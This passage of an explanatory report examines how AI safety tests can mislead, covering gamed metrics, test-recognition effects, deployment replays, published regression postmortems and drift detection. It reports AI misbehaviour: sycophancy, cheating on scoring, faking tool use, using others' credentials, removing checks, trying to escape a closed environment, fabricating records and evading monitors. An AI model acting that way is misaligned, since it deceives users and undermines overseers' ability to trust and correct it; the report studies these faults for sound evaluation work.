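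*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled as testing the same capability usually ranked models in similar ways. Those labelled as testing refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs produced nearly unrelated or even opposite rankings. The paper notes that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so this disagreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. But if a developer reports better "refusal" on one benchmark, readers can't assume that another refusal benchmark would show the same improvement. A developer with several to choose from could report only the one that improved.

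### A measure designed to resist gaming

*Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) asks whether an auditor could choose a measure that is harder to exploit. It models a regulator that audits a platform's recommendations to children. A detector scores each post from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks, and the platform passes if the average stays below a published limit. The platform can choose between several versions of the same content, such as different captions or paraphrases.

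Suppose a harmful post gets a harm score of 0.85 in its original wording and 0.10 in another. If the limit is 0.10, a platform can pass by recommending only the second wording, even though every recommendation is still harmful. The remedy is to group versions with the same meaning and give each one the highest score in its group. Both wordings then score 0.85, so the platform can't lower its score by switching between them.

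This rule also limits how much harm a platform can conceal:

harmful share of recommendations ≤ average score / α + η.

To find α, the auditor takes the highest detector score in each harmful group, then the lowest of those values. η is the largest share of recommendations that errors in the auditor's labels could affect. With an α of 0.85, a limit of 0.20 and no label errors, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful.

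The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The auditor must publish the groups in advance, and every version in a group must be equally harmful. The detector must also recognise at least one version in each harmful group. If its best result for one group is 0.05, the formula gives a limit of 400%, which is uninformative. An average error rate for the labels isn't enough, because the platform could recommend only the posts that the auditor had mislabelled. The guarantee doesn't cover lobbying over the rules or new versions outside the published groups.

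In 500 simulated catalogues with a limit of 0.20, a platform that maximised its own benefit recommended 100% harmful content under ordinary scoring and 11.6% on average under the new rule. Burnat and Davidson built the catalogues so that the detector recognised the original harmful posts and each of those posts had a low-scoring alternative. The simulations therefore illustrate the argument but don't show how often real platforms could do this.

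The shop could borrow the idea by grouping rewordings of each attack and scoring the agent on the most successful one. Blocking only the best-known wording would then no longer improve the score. But the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If ten rewordings each succeed 10% of the time and the team runs each one 20 times, the highest observed rate will be about 21% on average. The team should rerun the worst wording and use the new result, and try the same number of wordings on both versions.

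### What the remedies cost

**Held-out and rotated items** are the main defence against fixes that work only on the test items. The team hides some items from the engineers or replaces items before they become familiar. Even hidden items become less useful over time, because the team learns a little about them each time it uses them to choose between versions. They also don't stop an agent from refusing everything or exploiting a faulty grader, since these tactics also work on unseen items.

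Yu and colleagues note that benchmarks traditionally reuse fixed items so that results stay comparable. If the shop writes new items for each release and compares the result with the baseline's old score, it can't pair the results item by item. In the earlier 1,000-item example, it would then need about 2.3 times as many items for the same precision. Running the baseline on the new items avoids this, but only while the baseline is still available.

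**Paired measures** make it harder to trade one quality for another. If the shop reports over-refusal alongside harmful compliance, an agent that refuses everyone will do badly on over-refusal. An agent that sends everyone to staff could still do well on both, so the shop also needs to measure completed requests. Each added measure starts without a history, and the team can fill it in only for versions it can still run or re-score.

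**Reporting every candidate** lets readers estimate how much luck contributed to the best result. The rule needs to define "candidate" carefully, because a developer may save hundreds of intermediate versions during training and test most of them briefly. Singh and colleagues also propose limiting simultaneous private tests, for example to three variants per company. Neither rule changes the test, but new scores with a known number of candidates aren't directly comparable with old scores that might be the best of one or of fifty. A simpler remedy is to choose the best candidate on one set of items and report its result on another.

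**Transcript review** can catch an agent that exploits the scoring, but it is slow. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of 6,390 transcripts, many with more than 10,000 words. If each had 10,000, one person reading 250 words a minute would need over 4,000 hours to read them all. Spot checks are faster but easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, a sample of 50 transcripts has a 61% chance of containing no cheating.

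CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, recommends using AI tools to help search transcripts for cheating. In its own tool, three AI models review and score each transcript, and the program combines their scores. People then check the cases of successful cheating that CAISI reports. When a team improves such a monitor, it has to run the new version on the baseline's transcripts too, as with any new grader. If a developer also trains its model to avoid the monitor's alarms, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

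Reviewers will also find faults in the test that the team needs to fix, and each fix changes the measure. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a change to a score for how reliably agents use the command line. The old score counted the turns an agent took to recover from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. The new score counts errors per command. It is clearly better, but many models' results shifted when Arena introduced it.

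Outside evaluators have less reason to flatter a product, and they can keep their test items from its developer. But they see only the versions they receive. Chatbot Arena was an outside evaluator, and companies still chose which results to publish. A contract could require the developer to disclose how many versions it had tested beforehand and on what.

Different evaluators may also give an agent different tools or allow it different actions. NIST (2025) recommends that each benchmark have standard rules for what agents may do, which would make results from different evaluators easier to compare. Until those rules exist, the shop should have the same evaluator test both versions.

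## Do before-and-after tests predict behaviour in real use?

Even if the shop's test is large, fairly scored and unknown to the engineers, it can misrepresent how the agent will treat customers. The test items may differ from what customers ask, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If these faults affect both versions equally, they largely cancel out in a comparison. But a change to the agent can also change how much they distort its results.

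Suppose attacks make up half the test items but only 1% of real conversations. After an update, the agent handles 90% of attacks correctly, up from 60%, but only 97% of ordinary requests, down from 99%.

| | Baseline | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Test score, with half the items attacks | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| Success in real use, with 1% attacks | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The test score rises by 14 points while the failure rate in real use more than doubles, from 1.4% to 3.1%. The shop might still prefer the new version, because a leaked address does more harm than a muddled answer about a parcel. Weighting the two groups by their share of real traffic would show the increase in failures, but only if the ordinary test items resemble what customers write. Engineers may write test items that ask one clear question and leave out the pasted emails and changes of subject found in real messages.

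### When one version recognises the test more often

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Typical clues are invented data, tool results that contradict each other, and obstacles that look planted. If a version recognises the test in a share a of its runs,

test score = (1 − a) × success when unaware + a × success when aware.

Suppose the baseline recognises the test in 20% of runs and the new version does so in 80%. Both succeed 80% of the time when they don't think they are being tested, and neither ever mistakes a real customer for a test, so they are equally good in real use.

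| Success when aware | Baseline's score | New version's score | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no effect) | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 95% (the agent takes more care) | 83 | 92 | +9 |
| 60% (the agent misjudges what testers want) | 76 | 64 | −12 |

Greater awareness of being tested can also hide a real decline. If both versions succeeded 95% of the time when aware, but the new version's success rate when unaware fell to 70%, the new version would still score 90 against the baseline's 83 because it was aware more often.

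The team might try to correct for this by counting only the runs in which the model showed no awareness of being tested. But models recognise the more artificial items more easily, so the remaining runs might cover different items for each version. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

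A small experiment on two successive Anthropic models shows how large the effect can be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave both models a task that tempts an agent to take a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

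| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, by 23 points without the sentence and by 46 points with it. The post describes the work as very tentative, and the figures come from one task, so they are weak evidence of how often either model cheats in general.

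Developers can expect models' awareness of being tested to change between versions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which look for misaligned behaviour. "Metagaming" is reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during capabilities training of o3 and later models. Some alignment training at least doubled o3's evaluation awareness, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. A fix can therefore change both an agent's behaviour and its ability to recognise the test of that fix. More recently, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of awareness than in GPT-6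 Astra.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test both representative and hard to recognise is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method with five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current version, after removing information that identifies users. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
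2. Have the candidate version write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, and use its rate in the replays as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

One evaluation covered four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. A GPT-5 model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing tool results or producing hateful content.

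The direction of change is easier to predict. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI also has a fixed test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real requests that led earlier models to misbehave and covers only disallowed content. Of the 13 large changes that both methods could predict, the replays got 12 right and the fixed test got seven.

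This lead is partly due to extremism, which accounted for three of the fixed test's six errors. No version gave an unsafe reply to the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. Without extremism, the replays were right in nine of the ten remaining cases and the fixed test in seven. A team also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. With smaller changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the fixed test in 16.

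**Forecasting the rate itself** is harder. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. The announcement says the worst errors can be "roughly 10x larger". In the paper, the worst error for GPT-5.4 is a factor of 21. The table gives five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

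| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A team that compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's real rate would have expected calculator hacking to fall by about 85%, but it more than tripled.

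The same behaviour also provides the best evidence for the third step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues' automated search detected it when they later ran the search on replays for that model. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common fault that they already knew about.

### Did the replays beat a simple guess?

The simplest forecast is that rates of misbehaviour will not change. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But they were not more accurate overall on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). The paper's table gives a median error of about 1.5 for both methods, but the worst error was a factor of 21 for the replays and about 5 for the no-change forecast.

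The replays did better than the fixed test on six of nine kinds of disallowed content (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmation, because they corrected mistakes in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. Their first forecasts, registered before GPT-5.4's release, beat neither alternative at the 5% level. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the real rates. The announcement calls the forecasts "pre-registered" without explaining this history.

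The method is therefore more useful for detecting large changes than for estimating every rate. It could easily improve, because most of the largest errors had a technical cause. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in use, so the replay set-up must have caused the difference. They suspect their sampling software, which differed from the software used to serve real users, and have since fixed this. They calculate that the worst error would have been about 2.5 without such differences. A team can reduce the problem by replaying conversations with both versions and comparing the two simulated rates, as the paper does to predict the direction of change.

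### Did the models recognise the replays?

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition by asking GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts as real use or a test. They also used a monitor to check the model's written reasoning for metagaming.

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 61.87% |
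| Tests of reward hacking (exploiting the scoring) | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |

The replays were about as hard to recognise as real conversations. Many of the ordinary tests were recognisable by their exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, in which leading models were already good at spotting tests.

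Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change things. If the shop replayed a month of conversations with live tools, the new version might issue hundreds of second refunds. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools, using 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A judge model, given one real and one simulated continuation, labelled the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. They had tuned the simulating model against this kind of judge, so a different judge might still distinguish the two.

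### Limits of replays

A replay tests only the new version's next reply. The earlier turns still contain the old version's answers, so the team can't see where the new version would have taken the conversation. Preliminary trials with several replies in a row didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but they provide little evidence about agents that work for hours. Customers may also start asking for different things once a new version can do more.

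OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A severe failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, so testers still need to search for such failures deliberately.

Rates of misbehaviour in real use also change while the same model stays in service. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more within one model's period of use than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain some of this variation. Someone comparing real use before and after a new model's release can therefore mistake the effect of a busy holiday week or a new instruction for the effect of the model.

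Outsiders seldom have access to a developer's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time. That is better than guessing but a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model. The shop is better placed than most outsiders because it can replay its own customers' conversations after removing names and addresses.

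### Worse behaviour in the test than in use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study for OpenAI, tested whether agents respect warnings they come across during long tasks and compared the results with similar decisions in real use. The agents behaved worse in the tests than in real use, which is the opposite of what people usually worry about. According to the news site Infobae, the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

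All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Awareness alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, because telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its performance.

The model's guess about the test's purpose mattered more. Infobae reports that the model succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. A warning in a file can look like an instruction planted by an attacker, so a model that expects an injection test may think it is right to ignore the warning.

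These two rates alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, since clearer warnings might make both a correct guess and a good decision more likely. Hsu and Arnesen therefore told agents the purpose directly. Naming the correct purpose and naming an incorrect one moved performance substantially in opposite directions, which is much stronger evidence of a causal effect. This effect may also explain why one sentence affected Fable 5.2 so strongly, because the sentence mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured.

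A change in guesses alone could look like a fix. Suppose a baseline guesses "warnings" in 40% of runs and "injection" in 60%, while a new version guesses "warnings" in 60% and "injection" in 40%. With the success rates above, the score would rise from 38.2% to 45.9%, even if both versions respected warnings equally often in real use.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only roughly, so some of the difference may be because the real warnings were easier to follow. They studied six models and one kind of decision, and other tests could well show a gap in the opposite direction.

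### Fixed tests, monitoring and auditing agents

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, describes three approaches that the company combines because each misses different problems.

| Approach | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known fault has been repaired or has returned | They cover only risks that someone anticipated, in selected settings |
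| Monitoring of training and use, including replays | How models behave in the work they are given, and roughly how often they misbehave | It can miss rare faults and those its graders don't recognise |
| Auditing agents | What can go wrong when a capable adversary searches hard | The results don't give the rate in ordinary use |

Fixed tests are the most convenient way to compare versions because they give every version the same tasks. But models can work out how a test will score them, and agents sometimes exploit the scoring. Infobae reports that OpenAI expects to have to keep working on making tests realistic, because a set-up that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Replays may also look artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent results.

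OpenAI monitors models before public release, both during training and while its own staff use them. In one internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. Few test writers would have thought of this case, but once they know of it, they can add it to the fixed tests.

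Auditing agents are AI systems that use a large computing budget to look for failures in another model. OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave a closed environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* ("OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety"), from the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, reports that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources. The number of failures found by auditing agents, or by a red team, is therefore comparable between two versions only if these were the same for both.

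These are a company's descriptions of its own methods. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce announced a planned six-week outside review in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce staff would work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

### Can a biased test still rank two versions correctly?

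A team that only wants to know which version is safer may not need exact rates. If a test makes every version look 20 points worse than it is, the better version still gets the higher score. OpenAI's experience with a long-running agent gives this argument some support. The company reports that it built tests from failures seen in internal use, and that improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour once the agent was back in service.

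Whether the argument holds depends on how the gap between real use and the test differs between the two versions:

difference in test scores = difference in real use − difference in gaps,

where each version's gap is its success rate in real use minus its test score. If the gaps are equal, they cancel. If they are not, the real difference must be large enough to outweigh them. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the largest and smallest gaps differed by 27.2 points. The model with the largest gap would have to be more than 27.2 points better in real use just to get a higher test score than the model with the smallest.

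Successive versions of a product often differ by far less than that, and a fixed test such as Challenging Prompts can easily get small changes wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe replies about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the test, but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real use. Across all 27 comparisons, the test predicted the direction of change correctly only 59% of the time. Some of the changes in real use were too small for any method to predict, but the test also missed several large ones.

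A biased test is most likely to rank two versions correctly when both recognise it as a test equally often, guess the same purpose for it, and respond to its items much as they respond to real requests. These conditions are more likely to hold after a one-line change to a system prompt than after a switch to a newly trained model. The shop can check the first two by reading the models' reasoning, if the provider makes it available, and the third by replaying a sample of real conversations with both versions.

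It can also keep a record of whether each test result predicted the change in real use. If the test was right about nine of the last ten releases, luck is unlikely to explain it, since coin flips would do at least that well only about 1% of the time. Six out of ten would be little better than guessing, since coin flips would do at least that well 38% of the time. Even if the test always ranked the versions correctly, the shop couldn't tell from the ranking alone whether the better version is safe enough. If its release gate allows one leak in 10,000 conversations, it needs an estimate of the leak rate in real use.

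## Why have regressions reached users despite testing?

Large developers test their versions far more thoroughly than the shop could, yet they still release regressions and learn about them from users. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such cases. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, but both companies admit mistakes they could have left out.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

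In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually. One change turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

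The combined version generally did well on offline tests, which use stored prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it.

No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. The A/B test was unlikely to detect it because the test partly relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people like flattery, training on their ratings produces more of it, and the added flattery raises scores on a test based on those ratings. OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, an explanation reposted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

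Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who try each model by hand, said that the new version felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the model anyway because the user results were good, and later called this the wrong decision. The warning looks clearer in hindsight, because testers may also feel uneasy about many versions that turn out well. OpenAI doesn't say how often this happens.

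The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

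### Anthropic's serving faults, August–September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. The company blames infrastructure alone, but the software that serves a model is part of its version, so users were still getting new, worse versions of the same models.

| What changed | Effect | Start | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
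| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse replies from Sonnet 4 | 5 August | From 4 September |
| Some servers received a wrong setting | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

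The third fault surfaced after an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and it added a workaround. In August it fixed what it thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. That fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

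Before making such changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then tries the change on a small "canary" group. The company says these evaluations "simply didn't capture" the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests and wasn't continuously running quality tests on the systems that served users. Tests on a correctly configured server can't detect live requests being sent to the wrong one.

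The routing fault was also rare at first, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Suppose that correctly routed requests fail 4% of the time and misrouted ones 14%.

| Share misrouted | Overall failure rate | Runs needed before and after the fault |
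|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 4.08% | About 950,000 each |
| 16% | 5.6% | About 2,800 each |

The last column gives the number of independent runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. An ordinary benchmark could not have detected the fault in its first weeks, even on live servers. Some users noticed the fault much more than you would expect from the average, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

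Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations, and each fault had different symptoms. Even when complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. An early status notice, quoted by Willison (2025), used the phrase "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, and the later account gave the 16% figure.

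Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other two changes. It also developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones and said it would run quality tests continuously on live systems.

### The Claude Code complaints, spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, attributes this to three changes in the software around the models.

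| Change | Dates in effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March – 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March – 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt limited the length of replies | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

For the first change, the tests correctly showed that medium effort gave slightly weaker results and much shorter waits. Anthropic accepted that tradeoff, but users disagreed with it, and most of them never changed the default.

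The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but it kept doing so at every later turn. As the agent worked, it lost the record of why it was doing so, and became forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without finding the bug. The bug affected only resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

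The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Anthropic gives no margin of error, and one bad result among many tests could be noise, but the instruction was easy to delete.

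Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April. By then, the company had reversed two of the three changes and had not yet made the third. Fortune (2026) later reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by the company's responses. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had a real basis but that the models were not the cause.

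Anthropic reversed the changes and reset its subscribers' usage limits. It said that more of its staff would use the same build as the public, and that it would test every change to the system prompt on each model separately. The faults did not affect its API, so anyone testing the models directly through it would have missed them.

### Why more of the same tests would not have helped

More offline prompts or a larger A/B test would not have caught the GPT-4o regression, because none of the measures penalized sycophancy. The testers' unease could have led to a new measure. In a day or two, a team could write a hundred prompts in which users state false beliefs or risky plans, then compare how often the old and new versions agree. This would let the team investigate a vague warning without letting every hunch block a release.

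When the live system differs from the tested one, the team has to send its test items through the same path as customers' requests. For the shop, this means testing through the public website, with returning customers, long conversations and sessions left open over lunch.

Reporting results separately by server, software build and session age keeps a regression in one group from being diluted in the overall average. In the routing example, about 125 runs on each group of servers would be enough to distinguish a failure rate of 14% from one of 4%, while detecting the regression in the overall average would take 950,000 runs. But the team has to think of the right groups, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to suspect those servers.

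### What customers can do about unannounced changes

A company that rents its model has less information about it than the developer does. *Silent Updates* (2026) examines whether public disclosures let outsiders tell when a deployed model has changed. If they don't, a published safety evaluation may describe a version that is no longer in use.

The simplest precaution is to pin a dated model version. The shop should also set options such as reasoning effort explicitly, since a provider can change the defaults. But pinning normally keeps only the model constant, so it would not have protected a Sonnet 4 customer from the routing fault.

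In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. An endpoint is one provider's service for one model. They detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms.

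A customer can also rerun a small fixed set of items on a schedule, with the same controls as in any before-and-after comparison. Abbas and colleagues recommend adding fresh requests, because the fixed set may not cover what customers have started to ask. Frequent benchmarking gets expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

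Daily testing produces false alarms for the same reason as testing fifty measures at once. At the 5% level, the shop has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days even if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) explains that ordinary tests assume the sample size is fixed in advance, and continuous monitoring violates that assumption. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An "anytime-valid" test raised them on only 3% and detected 83–100% of the real changes, depending on the kind of change.

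One kind of anytime-valid test works like a series of bets that something has changed, starting with a stake of 1. If nothing has changed, the bets make no profit on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The shop can therefore check every day and raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20, while keeping the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%.

### Model Equality Testing

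A model's replies can change while its scores stay the same, so comparing the replies themselves is more sensitive than comparing scores. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat this as a standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

The shop would first choose about 25 prompts and collect ten replies to each from the version it trusts. Later, it would collect another ten replies to each from the live service, with the same settings. For every pair of replies to the same prompt, it calculates a similarity, the share of positions at which both have the same token. It then averages the similarities and combines them:

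distance = (similarity among old replies) + (similarity among new replies) − 2 × (similarity between old and new replies).

If nothing has changed, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If old replies match each other at 60% of positions on average, new replies match each other at 64%, and old replies match new ones at only 48%, the distance is 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.28.

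To check whether chance could explain this, the shop mixes the old and new replies, splits them at random into two equal groups, and recalculates the distance, repeating the process, say, 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm no more than about 5% of the time.

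Gao and colleagues tried the method on models they had altered by storing the weights less precisely or adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The method detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic much less often. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some related Llama models only about 75% of the time.

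They then tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter 1% significance level. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each test cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, a connection the paper discloses. All of Together AI's endpoints passed.

A model can trigger an alarm without having become worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Passing is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, warns that the test covers only the sampled prompts and can't certify that a seller is providing the right model.

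### Cheaper and more sensitive detectors

Later methods use very short replies, which makes frequent checks affordable. Log-probability tracking sends the single letter "x" and compares the model's probabilities for possible first tokens. B3IT, which Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses prompts on which two first tokens are almost tied at temperature zero, so even a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model outputs.

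*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that converts short replies into lists of numbers, compares them every few hours and adds up the evidence with an anytime-valid test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly asks a model to choose from a few options, such as numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each one.

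| Method | Reported accuracy | Cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915, against 0.670 for Model Equality Testing | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| B3IT | 0.90, against 0.61 for Model Equality Testing at similar cost | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Stability Monitor | Detected four of five kinds of change at the next check | 800 short requests per check |
| Miao and colleagues' test | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models | 250 requests, or $0.003–0.048, per check |

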